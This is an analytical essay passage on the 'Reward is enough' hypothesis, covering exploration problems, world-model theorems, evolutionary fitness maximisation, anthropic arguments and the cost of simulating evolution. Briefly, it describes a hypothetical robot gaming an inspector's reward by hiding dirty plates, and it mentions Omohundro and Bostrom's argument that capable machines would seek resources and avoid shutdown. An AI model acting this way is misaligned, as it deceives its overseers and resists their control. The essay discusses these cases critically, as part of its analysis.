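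Silver and colleagues treat language similarly, as a way of influencing others. On general intelligence, they argue that earning a single reward, such as a full stomach or a charged battery, requires an agent to achieve many subgoals, including foraging, fighting and fleeing.

### When a simpler life pays as well

Vacslav Glukhov, who works on artificial intelligence at JPMorgan Chase, uses the kitchen robot to argue against the hypothesis. In *Reward is not enough* (2022, not the Interconnects piece of the same name), he says that a robot could maximise cleanliness by destroying every source of mess, including utensils, pets, children and their parents. He concludes that a person has to tell the robot in advance what it must not do, because nobody can let it learn by trial and error that killing is wrong.

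This is mostly a point about safety, but it also affects step 1. A robot that can get rid of the children doesn't need the social skill to make them tidier, and it could do so without harming them, by locking the kitchen door. Silver and colleagues can reply that the reward comes from human inspection, and that an inspector would give a locked kitchen a low score. A robot that has to satisfy an inspector does need a wider range of abilities. But if the inspector comes only occasionally, the robot might score well by hiding dirty plates in a cupboard before each visit. The abilities a reward requires depend on which shortcuts the environment allows, and these are hard to list in advance.

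Abilities also have drawbacks. Glukhov's example is a web-building spider, which has poor eyesight and an excellent sense of touch. Suppose sharper eyes would bring the spider ten more flies a month but use up the energy of fifteen. The spider would then do better with poor eyes. Glukhov considers such trade-offs "fatal" to the idea of a single reward, because he thinks benefits and drawbacks have no common unit. That seems too strong, since energy serves fairly well as a common unit for a spider. The example does show that an environment requires only those abilities whose benefits outweigh their drawbacks. Glukhov also observes that plants are the most successful organisms on Earth by biomass, with bacteria a distant second, and neither has a brain.

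Silver and colleagues can reply that an agent with a squirrel's body can't choose to live like an oak tree. This answers the objection that plants succeed without intelligence, but a squirrel could still get by with fewer abilities than the example assumes, for instance by eating from the same garden bird table all year and never burying a nut.

### The berry problem

Even if an agent needs an ability to earn high reward, it may never earn high reward. One of Silver and colleagues' examples of perception is telling healthy food from poisonous food, and a simple version of that task shows how this can happen.

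Suppose half the berries in a forest are good, and eating one earns a reward of 1. The other half are poisonous, and eating one earns −4. Leaving a berry alone earns 0. A forager judges each berry by sight, is right with probability p, and eats the berries it judges to be good. Its average reward per berry is

½ × p × 1 + ½ × (1 − p) × (−4) = 2.5p − 2

The first part comes from the good berries it eats and the second from the poisonous ones it eats by mistake. The forager can also ignore its eyes and never eat a berry.

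| Accuracy | Reward per berry if it trusts its eyes | Reward per berry if it chooses the better option |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | −0.75 | 0 |
| 70% | −0.25 | 0 |
| 80% | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The highest reward requires perfect sorting, so the environment demands perception in just the sense that Silver and colleagues intend. But a forager that starts by guessing does best to stop eating berries, and improving its accuracy from 50% to 80% does not increase its reward. Once it has stopped eating, it no longer gets the feedback it needs to learn which berries are poisonous.

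The size of the gap depends on the penalty. If eating a poisonous berry carries a penalty of c, the forager breaks even at an accuracy of c/(1 + c). With a penalty of 1, any improvement over guessing earns reward immediately. With a penalty of 99, accuracy below 99% is useless. Environments that require more accurate eyesight therefore have a longer stretch of improvement that earns no reward.

The forager could get across the gap in several ways. One is to accept a loss on its first berries in order to learn. If it could learn to sort perfectly by eating 40 berries indiscriminately, it would lose 60 in reward and recover the loss after another 120 berries. Over a life of thousands of berries, the best policy includes this early loss. But the forager has to expect the later benefit before it has any evidence for it, and a learner that repeats only what has already worked will give up after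 a few mouthfuls.

A richer forest could also help. If one berry in ten is obviously good, the forager can start with those and gradually try the rest. Its eyesight may improve for other reasons, such as the need to spot hawks, so that it can judge berries with 80% accuracy before it ever eats one. It might watch which berries its mother picks. Some animals may be born wary of certain foods, as later sections discuss. These possibilities support the claim that richness matters, but a particular environment may offer none of them.

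Animal trainers know the problem well. Glukhov quotes the behaviourist psychologist B. F. Skinner, who explained that a trainer can shape complicated behaviour by "arranging a graded series of contingencies of reinforcement". The trainer rewards rough attempts first and gradually requires more, but nobody does this for the berry forager.

### Whether the argument explains too much

In his TechTalks reply, Herbert Roitblat argues that the hypothesis is circular and so vague that it would fit any observation. He says Silver and colleagues take an ability that solves some problem and conclude that reward for solving the problem is enough to explain the ability.

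Roitblat compares this with Skinner's book *Verbal Behavior*, which explained speech by past rewards. The linguist Noam Chomsky objected in 1959 that someone looking at a painting might say "Dutch" or "crooked", or suggest lunch. Whatever the person said, Skinner could claim afterwards that some feature of the painting and some earlier reward had produced it.

The biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin made a similar complaint about evolutionary explanations in 1979, and Roitblat borrows one of their cases, the claim by some writers that the Aztecs practiced human sacrifice because they were short of meat. But the Aztecs had other sources of protein, and only privileged people, who already had enough to eat, ate parts of the victims. If the Aztecs had killed people to feed the hungry, they would have shared the meat more widely.

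Roitblat offers this as a warning against inventing purposes, but it also shows how to test one. The meat explanation wrongly predicted who would eat. Similarly, if squirrels bluff to protect their food, they should do it more when other squirrels are watching. If they bluffed just as much when alone, that would be evidence against the explanation. Claims that a particular ability serves a particular reward can therefore be tested and found false. Roitblat's complaint is fairer against the general hypothesis, since its defenders could always suggest a different reward for behaviour that didn't fit.

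Roitblat's other main objection is that rewards "select among available alternatives" but cannot create them. A mouse thrown into a cave doesn't learn to fly and navigate by sonar, however useful this would be. Silver and colleagues could answer that an agent combines small, basic actions into new behaviour, just as a piano's 88 keys can be used to play pieces nobody has played before. This is a good answer in principle, but an agent with ten possible actions has 10²⁰ different sequences of twenty, far too many to try, so it needs some way of guessing which are promising. A reader commenting on Roitblat's article adds that evolution may have built such guesses into animals through the rewards of survival and reproduction.

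Glukhov makes a related claim about inventions. Sending a message several times protects it from errors. Each repetition makes an error much less likely but takes longer to send, so there is a best number of repetitions, and trial and error could find it. A much more efficient method is to send the message once with a short summary, such as a checksum, that lets the receiver detect and often repair mistakes. Glukhov argues that adjusting the number of repetitions never leads to this idea, and that an agent trained on a single reward could never reach it. He is right about the first point, but the second doesn't follow, because an agent might search for methods as well as adjust numbers, and he gives no proof that such a search must fail.

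More broadly, Glukhov argues that the hypothesis revives two discredited theories, behaviourism and "economic man", the perfectly self-interested calculator of older economics. States, actions and rewards correspond closely to the behaviourists' stimuli, responses and reinforcements. Silver and colleagues anticipate the comparison and reply that a reinforcement learning agent can build and use an internal state. Glukhov answers that even radical behaviourists accepted inner states but thought them secondary. He seems right about the history, but the agent's use of its internal state still matters. A robot whose internal state includes a map of the building can plan a route it has never taken, whereas a behaviourist would try to explain the route from past reinforcement alone.

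Glukhov's examples against economic man are inventors and criminals. He argues that the typical inventor can expect little or no money for the effort, and that most criminals would earn more in ordinary jobs, yet people go on inventing and stealing. This counts against the idea that people maximise income, but the hypothesis doesn't require this, and an inventor may value the work itself. However, if the reward can include a sense of calling, status, excitement or whatever else the case requires, it becomes hard to name a choice that would count against the hypothesis. Defending it in this way leads to the vagueness that Roitblat complains about. Defenders could avoid this by specifying the reward before looking at the behaviour, which Silver and colleagues do for the pebble collector but not for people.

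### A theorem with the same shape

Step 1 of the demand argument has a rigorous counterpart. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned a world model, meaning an estimate of how likely each action is to lead from each state to each other state.

Their goals are sequences of subgoals, possibly with alternatives, such as "fix the machine, or find an engineer and report the fault". The number of subgoals in the longest sequence is the depth n. The agent doesn't have to be perfect. For every goal up to depth n, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If P is the true probability of some transition and P̂ the estimate that one can extract from the agent's choices, then

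|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose that pressing a button brings the lift straight away with probability 0.7, and that the letter robot from earlier sections has to press it ten times. With its first move, the robot must bet either that the lift will come straight away more than r times or that it will do so at most r times. The chance of more than 6 immediate arrivals is about 65%, and the chance of more than 7 is about 38%, so a robot that bets well will choose "more than" when r is 6 and "at most" when r is 7. Anyone who sees where it switches can work out that the probability is about 0.7, even if the robot's program contains no number for it.

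For a robot that achieves at least 90% of the best possible success rate on all goals up to depth 101, the formula limits the error to about 0.07. But if the lift breaks down only once in a thousand presses, the limit is nearly 0.005, so the robot could treat breakdowns as impossible and still satisfy the theorem. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that cares only about the next step need not have any world model, because it has to know which action is best but not how likely that action is to work.

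The theorem assumes a finite environment whose probabilities never change, and an agent that sees everything relevant and doesn't act at random. It also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, which rules out death. This last assumption fits poorly with Richens and colleagues' suggestion that the result could explain how planning and other abilities arose in animals that risked dying if they failed.

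Some of these assumptions can be relaxed. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. All of the agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's conditions. The models extracted from them were still accurate on average, and more accurate for agents that could handle deeper goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act at random and can't see their whole environment.

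Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, consider an agent that may be in any of several environments and isn't told which. Suppose the letter robot works in two buildings with identical lobbies, but the lift is on the left in one and on the right in the other. To do nearly as well as possible in both, the robot must have different memories in each by the time it reaches the lobby. If a staircase straight ahead serves equally well in both buildings, it doesn't need to remember which one it is in. This is a precise version of the objection about simpler lives, since an agent doesn't need the ability if one action works everywhere.

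Yamin and colleagues also calculate how close the robot's return must be to the best possible before the conclusion holds. If the robot always reaches the lobby within ten steps, a wrong turn there lowers its reward by 1, and the discount is 0.9 per step, its return must be within about 0.17 of the best possible. If it may take fifty steps to reach the lobby, the margin is about 0.003. An agent that discounts the future can therefore lack an ability that matters only later and still score close to the maximum.

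In *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026), Nayebi reaches similar conclusions for agents that do well on average. He stresses that no such theorem can show that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test.

These results show that success requires world models and memory, whereas Silver and colleagues only presume that the squirrel's success requires its abilities. However, the theorems concern step 1 and assume step 2, because they start from an agent that already succeeds. They also start from success at many goals, which is close to what Silver and colleagues mean by general intelligence, and none of them shows that a reward for pebbles leads to that kind of success. Richens and colleagues also conclude that training an agent to handle a wide range of tasks must be at least as hard as learning an accurate model of the world. This is less encouraging for the learning conjecture,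 because where nobody can learn such a model, no agent will have the general competence either.

### Pebbles, pain and corporations

The pebble collector supports step 5, that the choice of reward matters little. Silver and colleagues suggest that the machine may have to find beaches, understand how tides move pebbles, use vehicles, quarry and shape new pebbles, persuade people to help and found a corporation. They think the squirrel, too, would develop much the same abilities if it maximised its survival time or its offspring, or minimised its pain. Different rewards share many subgoals, so a squirrel pursuing any of these would probably have to see, climb and avoid hawks.

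Pain is a poor example for this point. Suppose a squirrel receives −1 for each painful day and nothing otherwise, and its return is the total up to its death. A squirrel that lives for 1,000 days, 100 of them painful, scores −100. One that dies jumping from a tall tree on its first day scores −1. If the squirrel instead receives 1 for each day without pain, the long life scores 900 and the jump scores 0. Both rewards score a painless day 1 higher than a painful one, but only the second gives the squirrel a reason to learn to climb. The same problem affects hunger, which Silver and colleagues also describe as something to minimise.

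Pebbles, by contrast, are a favourable choice because there is no limit to how many the machine can collect, so almost any new ability could bring in a few more. A squirrel with enough nuts for the winter has much less to gain from a new ability. The claim that many rewards would be enough is still plausible for rewards that make a long life worthwhile and are hard to use up. It is an empirical claim, though, and a later section describes experiments that vary the reward.

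The corporation example resembles an argument about the dangers of artificial intelligence. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro, in 2008, and later the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a sufficiently capable machine would try to acquire resources and avoid being switched off, whatever its final goal, because both help with almost any goal. Vamplew and colleagues compared the pebble collector with the paperclip maximiser, the best-known illustration of this argument. Glukhov lists Bostrom's discussion of the paperclip maximiser as a variant of the reward-is-enough hypothesis.

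Both arguments assume that the same means are useful for very different goals. Omohundro and Bostrom use this premise to predict what an already intelligent machine will want, while Silver and colleagues use it to predict that a machine that maximises reward will become intelligent. Silver and colleagues write that the ability to generate intelligence may be "orthogonal" to the goal, which echoes Bostrom's view that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. They present the corporation only as a sign of ability and don't discuss its dangers.

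The corporation example raises the same problem as the berries, on a larger scale. A machine that picks up 500 pebbles a day by hand loses 500 for every day it spends trying to hire people, and its first attempts at persuasion will probably bring in none. If it learned from its pebble count alone, it would have good reason to go back to collecting by hand. A machine with an accurate model of people and markets could work out in advance that a company would later bring in more than enough pebbles to make up for the lost days. But it would need to have learned that model from something other than its early failures at running a company.

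## Evolution as evidence that reward can produce intelligence

The berry forager might not become intelligent even in an environment that required intelligence, but natural selection has produced intelligence at least once, in humans. If selection counts as maximising a reward, then human evolution is a known case of reward maximisation producing intelligence.

### Fitness as a reward

Silver and colleagues argue that evolution fits their hypothesis rather than competing with it. At an abstract level, natural selection maximises fitness, meaning an individual's reproductive success, by trying out many individuals and mixing and mutating their genes. They therefore treat reproductive success as "one possible reward signal" that has driven the emergence of natural intelligence. On their account, selection may explain the brain a baby is born with, and trial-and-error learning may explain how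 that brain develops into an adult's. Engineers can choose other rewards and methods, which might lead to very different kinds of intelligence.

If reproductive success is the reward, it is less clear what the agent is. A squirrel wants nuts, not descendants, and it never learns how many descendants it will have. Reproductive success changes the mix of genes in the population, so the population is the learner and each squirrel's life is one trial. Evolution supports the main hypothesis more than the learning conjecture, because no squirrel learns from its reproductive success.

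Silver and colleagues don't spell out an argument from evolution to their hypothesis, but it would presumably go like this:

1. Natural selection maximises one quantity, reproductive success.
2. Natural selection produced intelligence.
3. So maximising one quantity can produce intelligence.
4. So maximising other rewards in other rich environments would probably produce it too.

Biologists disagree about step 1. Step 4 claims far more than step 3, because something that happened once may have been very unlikely.

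### Whether natural selection maximises anything

The most general description of evolutionary change is an equation by the population geneticist George Price. *The purpose of adaptation* describes it as the sum of a selection part and a transmission part. For a trait z, such as the number of buried nuts a squirrel can remember,

change in average z = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w Δz)/w̄

Here w is the number of young a parent leaves, and w̄ is its average. The selection part, Cov(w, z)/w̄, is large when parents with more of the trait z leave more young. In the transmission part, Δz is the average difference in the trait between a parent and its young.

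Suppose, for simplicity, that each squirrel reproduces alone. Two squirrels remember 10 nuts each and leave one young each, and two remember 20 each and leave three each. The average parent remembers 15 nuts. If the young exactly resemble their parents, two of them remember 10 nuts and six remember 20, for an average of 17.5. The selection part is therefore 2.5. But if harmful mutations make every young squirrel remember three fewer nuts than its parent, the transmission part is −3 and the average falls to 14.5, even though squirrels with better memories leave three times as many young.

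Ronald Fisher's "fundamental theorem of natural selection" concerns the case in which the trait is fitness itself. *A simple completion of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection* (Grafen, 2020) states that the part of the change in average fitness due to natural selection equals the additive genetic variance in fitness. This is the variance from the separate effects of genes, which parents pass on reliably. To get the change per generation, one divides this variance by the average fitness. The four squirrels have fitnesses of 1, 1, 3 and 3, so the average is 2, the variance is 1, and selection should raise the average by 0.5. It does, because two of the eight young inherit a fitness of 1 and six inherit a fitness of 3, for an average of 2.5.

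The theorem covers only one part of the change in a population's fitness, so it doesn't show that selection always makes a population fitter, even though a variance is never negative. If the wood can feed only eight squirrels, for example, the eight young will leave eight survivors between them, and their average fitness will be 1 instead of 2.5. Fisher added terms for crowding and for a worsening environment, and Grafen's version adds two more, for mutation and for selection that favours intermediate values of a trait.

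Over long periods, these losses cancel nearly all the gains. Any population that neither dies out nor grows without limit, whether of bacteria or squirrels, averages about one surviving offspring per parent. Brains have grown enormously in some lineages over half a billion years, but the average "reward" has stayed about the same.

Selection can even lower average fitness. *Evolutionarily stable strategy analysis and its links to demography and genetics* lists two ways this can happen. One is recombination, which breaks up combinations of genes that work well together, and the other is frequency-dependent selection, in which the value of a trait depends on how many others have it.

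Suppose some squirrels store nuts and others steal them. If a fraction p of the population steals, a storer leaves 3 − 2p young and a thief leaves 4 − 2p. A thief always leaves one more than a storer, so stealing spreads until every squirrel steals, and the average number of young per squirrel falls from 3 to 2.

In *The formal darwinism project in outline*, the biologist Alan Grafen defends the idea that organisms maximise fitness, but not the idea that average fitness must rise. He says that when biologists talk of fitness maximisation, they mean that an organism behaves as if it were choosing the best option for its own reproduction, often counting its relatives' reproduction too, and not that some quantity always increases as a system changes. Roughly, if every animal is already doing the best thing open to it, selection has nothing left to favour. If some are not, genes that make their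 carriers do better will tend to spread. The thieving squirrels fit this account because each does better by stealing, whatever the others do.

Other cases are harder to fit with the idea that natural selection maximises fitness. Barry Sinervo and Curtis Lively reported in 1996 that male side-blotched lizards in California come in three types, each of which beats one of the others and loses to the third, as in rock-paper-scissors. The most common type keeps changing, and no type is best for long. Sarkar objects in *Formal Darwinism* that selection of this kind typically doesn't maximise average fitness, and that it is implausible that it maximises anything closely related to fitness.

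Chance is a further difficulty. The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane calculated in 1927 that a new gene that gives its carriers 1% more young has only about a 2% chance of spreading through a large population. Otherwise, the gene is lost because the few animals that carry it happen not to pass it on. In small populations, chance can also spread a slightly harmful gene to every animal.

In *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, the philosopher Jonathan Birch observes that the idea of fitness maximization has a bad reputation in population genetics but remains widespread elsewhere in biology. In *Fitness Maximization* (2017), he distinguishes four principles that people might have in mind and argues that none of them implies any of the others. For example, a biologist could show that squirrels forage about as well as they can without showing that selection raises their average fitness.

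Step 1 is therefore false if it means that selection steadily increases a fixed quantity, but roughly true if it means that heritable traits tend to spread when they help their owners leave more young than their neighbours do. The second reading is probably all that step 3 needs. Silver and colleagues can describe the storer's problem as an environment that gets harder as thieves become more common. That may even help their case, since a squirrel surrounded by thieves has a reason to learn to bluff. But the standard for success in this competition keeps changing, unlike the letter robot's fixed reward of 1 per delivery.

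### What one success shows

The philosopher David Chalmers and the roboticist Hans Moravec have both argued that since blind evolution produced human intelligence, engineers should be able to as well. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, reply that this argument assumes intelligence was not extraordinarily hard to evolve. Our own existence is poor evidence for that assumption, because however rarely intelligence evolves, everyone who wonders about it will live on a planet where it did.

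Suppose a trillion planets have life, and two hypotheses seem equally likely at first. On the "easy" hypothesis, intelligence evolves on one in ten of these planets, or 100 billion in total. On the "hard" hypothesis, it evolves on one in a billion, or 1,000 in total. Someone who picked one of the trillion planets at random and found intelligent life there should conclude that "easy" is 100 million times as likely as "hard". This reasoning doesn't directly apply to Earth, because nobody picked it at random.

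Philosophers disagree about how to reason in this situation, and Shulman and Bostrom compare the two leading rules. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, people reason as if they were a random sample from all observers of some kind, such as all intelligent beings that evolved. Every such being finds that intelligence evolved on its planet, whether this was easy or hard, so the discovery fits both hypotheses equally well and the odds stay even. This depends on the universe being large. If there were only 1,000 living planets, intelligence would be very unlikely to evolve on any of them under the hard hypothesis, so our existence would favour the easy one.

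Under the Self-Indication Assumption, people should also favour hypotheses on which more observers exist. There would be 100 million times as many planets with people like us if the easy hypothesis were true, so the odds become 100 million to one in its favour, as they were for the planet picked at random.

Shulman and Bostrom use an imaginary coin toss to show how the rules differ. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You wake up and find that you are in one of the first ten rooms. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, heads is now 100 times as likely as tails, because everyone is in those rooms after heads but only 1% of people are after tails. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, you should have started out thinking tails was 100 times as likely, because it creates 100 times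 as many people. Learning your room number then brings the odds back to even.

The second rule supports the evolutionary argument so strongly that it is hard to trust. Shulman and Bostrom's hard hypothesis puts the chance of intelligence evolving at one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Even if biologists found evidence that favoured this hypothesis by a trillion trillion to one, a follower of the rule should still bet ten billion dollars against a cent that it was false. The rule also makes it certain that there are infinitely many observers like us, as long as one initially gives this any probability above zero. Shulman and Bostrom add that if intelligence evolved very easily, it would usually do so early in a planet's life, so the rule may favour a moderate difficulty, where it takes several billion years.

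If the first rule is right, the existence of people alone gives step 4 almost no support. Other facts about Earth's history can still support it if observers wouldn't be bound to find them. The most useful are when events happened and what evolved in animals that are not our ancestors.

### Hard steps

The physicist Brandon Carter argued in 1983 that the timing of human evolution suggests intelligence is rare. People appeared when Earth was about 4.5 billion years old, and Carter took the Sun's lifetime, about 10 billion years, as the limit on how long life could last. The time evolution needs has no obvious connection to the Sun's lifetime, so it would be a strange coincidence if the two were about the same. If intelligence usually took much less time, we should expect to find ourselves on a much younger planet. Carter concluded that intelligence usually takes far longer to evolve than a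 planet has, and that on the few planets where it does evolve, it does so by luck and generally late.

He suggested that this luck was needed for one or two "hard steps", each of which has a small, constant chance of happening in any year. The chance that one such step has happened grows in proportion to time, and the chance that n of them have happened in order grows as the nth power of time. Among planets where all the steps happen before time T, the proportion that finish by an earlier time t is therefore

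(t/T)ⁿ

By recent estimates, Earth has only about another billion years before the Sun makes it uninhabitable. If people appeared 80% of the way through the habitable period, then with one hard step 80% of successful planets would have finished as early as Earth did. With three steps the figure is 51%, with seven it is 21% (as Shulman and Bostrom report from the economist Robin Hanson), and with 20 it is about 1%. The model suggests that there were only a few hard steps, and that ordinary selection was enough for everything in between. Shulman and Bostrom also infer that there was probably at most one hard step in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

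The timing of the steps is much weaker evidence of how hard each one was. Hanson compares evolution to someone who has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error. In the attempts that succeed, a lock that takes a million years on average will have taken about 0.2 or 0.3 hours, about as long as a lock that takes ten hours on average. On planets where evolution completed every step, the hard steps should therefore appear at roughly even intervals, however improbable they were.

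Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, which *Science Advances* published in 2025, argue that there may have been no hard steps at all. They consider the five most popular candidates, which are the origins of life, of photosynthesis that releases oxygen, of cells with a nucleus, of animals with many cells, and of *Homo sapiens*. People take these to be improbable mainly because each seems to have happened only once. Mills and colleagues offer other explanations:

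- Later examples may have died out without leaving a trace. The amoeba *Paulinella* acquired its own photosynthetic structures about 100 million years ago, long after the ancestors of plants acquired theirs, and only three such species are known. If they had lived and died out a billion years ago, nobody would know that this had happened twice.
- The first lineage to succeed may have prevented others from following. Once the ancestors of today's photosynthetic bacteria were established, for example, they may have outcompeted any rivals before these had worked out the chemistry.

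They attribute the delay mainly to oxygen. People can live permanently only where there is at least about 53–59% as much oxygen as in today's air. The atmosphere has reliably had that much for about 400 million years, or the last 9% of Earth's history. On this view, intelligence took a long time because conditions on Earth were not yet suitable for it, not because it was improbable.

Hanson (2025), in *Life Without Hard Steps?*, accepts that each step might have had to wait for the right conditions. But he says the reassessment doesn't explain why the steps are spread fairly evenly, why the gaps between them are about as long as the time life has left on Earth, or why the sky seems empty. He estimates that civilisations that spread through space arise only about once per million galaxies.

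Mills and colleagues do not claim to have refuted the older model. The even spacing is weaker evidence than Hanson suggests, since it rests on five events and depends on which landmarks one counts. Telescopes may eventually help settle the matter, because if Mills and colleagues are right, many sufficiently old Earth-like planets should have oxygen-rich atmospheres.

Both models leave some room for the reward-is-enough hypothesis. Most of the candidate steps, such as photosynthesis, have nothing to do with brains, so an engineer doesn't need to reproduce them to build an intelligent machine. Language is the step that matters most. Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, conjecture that the genetic code and symbolic language were the two really difficult transitions. In both cases, the code and its interpreter are useless without each other, so they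 have to develop together.

A simple example shows why this could be hard. Suppose calling out the location of food reduces an ape's expected offspring by 0.1, but adds 1 if everyone in the group understands. If only a fraction q understands, the net gain is q − 0.1, so calling is beneficial only when more than a tenth of the group understands. The first ape to call gains nothing, and neither does the first ape able to understand calls that nobody makes. This resembles the berry problem, except that the missing feedback depends on other animals. Some simpler signal, such as a cry of alarm, might get the group past the threshold. Prokopenko and colleagues do not prove that evolution rarely crosses this gap, but if that is true, language is an ability that would bring high reward and that maximising reward seldom produces.

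### Crows, octopuses and apes

Abilities that evolved independently in several lineages are better evidence than human intelligence alone, because any observers would find intelligence in their own ancestry, even if it rarely evolves. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses, a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system, lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses nevertheless have large nervous systems and good memories, and can use tools. The last common ancestor of people and crows lived about 300 million years ago. A crow named Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube.

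Shulman and Bostrom also report that crows and their relatives deceive others to protect stored food from thieves. This supports Silver and colleagues' claim that a squirrel needs to bluff, since these birds are only distantly related to squirrels but came to bluff in similar circumstances.

Apes are less useful as evidence than elephants. Apes are very clever, but most of their intelligence comes from ancestors they share with us, and any observer would expect its own ancestors to be clever. The elephant line separated from ours about 100 million years ago, and some researchers rate elephants' tool use, number sense and empathy as comparable to those of the great apes.

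Evolution seems to have produced memory, learning and tool use fairly easily once there were nervous systems. In a set of slides, Shulman lists three possible implications for human intelligence. It may also be easy to evolve. There may be a hard step between the abilities of a crow or a chimpanzee and our own. Or the wormlike ancestor may have had an unusually good design for a nervous system, a kind of luck that observers would be bound to find in their past. Eyes illustrate the last possibility. They evolved perhaps 40 times, but all use light-sensitive proteins called opsins, which the common ancestor already had.

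We also can't conclude much from the absence of a second species that builds radio telescopes. Humans have driven many species to extinction and already occupy the niche of a toolmaking animal, so a rival would have had little chance. Shulman and Bostrom also raise the possibility that a crow's intelligence is like a chess program's, excellent within its limits but impossible to extend to human abilities.

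Convergent evolution supports step 4 for the abilities of a crow, but not for language or science. It also provides little evidence about the effect of varying the reward, because selection favored reproductive success in crows, elephants and octopuses alike.

### The same reward for bacteria

Every living thing has been subject to that selection. If reproductive success is a reward, bacteria have had the same reward as people for billions of years. Shulman and Bostrom cite an estimate of 4–6 × 10³⁰ bacteria and similar cells alive today, compared with 10¹⁹ insects and fewer than 10¹⁰ people. Nearly all the organisms that maximising this reward has produced therefore have no neurons. Bacteria do sense chemicals and signal to one another, which Mills and colleagues describe as rudimentary cognition, but calling it intelligence would make the hypothesis much less interesting.

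Since the reward is the same, the difference between people and bacteria must come from environment, ancestry and chance. A bacterium that doubles every half hour gains little from remembering what happened months ago. A large brain uses a lot of energy and takes years to mature, and Shulman and Bostrom note that in a very dangerous environment an animal may die before it benefits from learning. Ancestry matters because an animal that already has eyes and hands can use a better brain at once, while a bacterium would first need thousands of other changes. Even a useful mutation may disappear by chance, as Haldane's calculation shows.

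This helps the hypothesis in one way, because Silver and colleagues never said that reward is enough in every environment. A bacterium's environment, which includes its own body, doesn't demand much intelligence. Silver and colleagues also expect different environments to produce different kinds of intelligence, such as echolocation in bats and tool use in chimpanzees.

But it also makes the hypothesis less informative. A bacterium in a person's gut lives on the same planet as the person, but the natural world is rich only for an animal with the senses and limbs to make use of it, and evolution had to produce those first. If reproductive success is common to all of life, it can't explain why some of life is intelligent, just as the rules of football don't explain why one team wins the league. The explanation has to come from the details of the environment and the starting point, but "Reward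 is enough" (2021) says that intelligence in some form doesn't depend on the environment's details.

So choosing a reward may be the easy part for an engineer. The evidence from evolution suggests that a machine's body, senses, starting abilities and environment matter much more than the choice of reward.

### The cost of doing it again

One could in principle copy evolution by simulating animals in a computer and letting the most successful ones reproduce. Shulman and Bostrom estimate how much computing power this would take. There are about 10¹⁹ insects, and if each has as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 10⁵, that makes 10²⁴ neurons. They multiply this by ten to include all other animals, for a total of 10²⁵. Simulating one neuron takes between about one and ten billion operations per second, depending on how much detail is needed. To fit a billion years of evolution into one year, the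 simulation would have to run a billion times faster than real time.

Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the computer would need to perform between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second. The figures above give about 10³⁴ at the low end, so their lower limit seems to be a thousand times too small. The fastest supercomputer when they wrote performed 10¹⁶. Ordinary computers were then improving by a factor of ten every 6.7 years, and at that rate reaching even 10³¹ would take a century.

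Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, made a similar estimate in a 2020 draft report on when transformative artificial intelligence might arrive. She assumed that all the nervous systems alive at any one time together performed about 10²⁵ operations per second for about 10¹⁶ seconds, which gives 10⁴¹ operations. This is close to the corrected low end of Shulman and Bostrom's range, about 3 × 10⁴¹ operations over the year. A computer 10,000 times as fast as the one Shulman and Bostrom mention would need about 30 trillion years to perform 10⁴¹ operations.

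These figures could be much too high. Much of the selection on Earth was for traits other than intelligence, such as resistance to parasites. Evolution also kept producing mutations that had always been fatal. Shulman and Bostrom think an engineer could avoid much of this waste, but they can't say whether that would save a factor of 10⁵ or 10²⁵.

The figures could also be too low. They cover one run on one planet, so if intelligence evolves on only one planet in a billion, an engineer should expect to need about a billion runs. They also leave out the computation needed to simulate the animals' environment, including wind, water and falling branches. Shulman and Bostrom doubt that a simulation would need to copy nature closely, and suggest that a simpler world designed to reward abstract reasoning and problem-solving might work better.

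That suggestion could save a great deal of computation. But if a programmer rewards simulated animals for solving reasoning problems and they learn to reason, this is little evidence that an ordinary reward would have done the same, because the programmer chose the reward to produce reasoning. To test that, the programmer would have to reward them for something like collecting pebbles, and would lose at least part of the saving in computation.

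Evolution is also inefficient because it uses so little information from each life. A squirrel may live for years and make millions of decisions, but selection depends only on how many young it leaves. An animal that learns during its life can use the result of each decision, and an engineer can build machines that do the same. The genome is also far too small to list everything that a squirrel or a person ends up knowing, so evolution must also have produced an ability to learn.

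## What animal brains learn from reward and what they inherit

An animal's number of offspring is known far too late to guide what it learns during its life. Silver and colleagues propose that it learns instead from an intrinsic reward, which its brain generates when, for example, it eats or gets hurt. Natural selection favoured brains whose rewards led animals to survive and breed, so learning from these rewards also serves fitness. This supports the hypothesis only if brains do learn from something like a reward, and if that reward explains most of what an animal becomes able to do.

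### Learning from surprise

In 1988 Sutton published a method of learning from rewards that arrive late, called temporal-difference learning. For each state s, the learner keeps an estimate V(s) of the return it can expect from there. When it moves from state sₜ to state sₜ₊₁ and receives the reward rₜ₊₁, it calculates

δₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

This is the temporal-difference error, and γ is the discount factor. The first two terms give the learner's latest estimate of the old state's value, and the last term is its previous estimate. The learner then adds αδₜ to V(sₜ), where the learning rate α is a number between 0 and 1. The estimate therefore rises when the outcome is better than expected and falls when it is worse.

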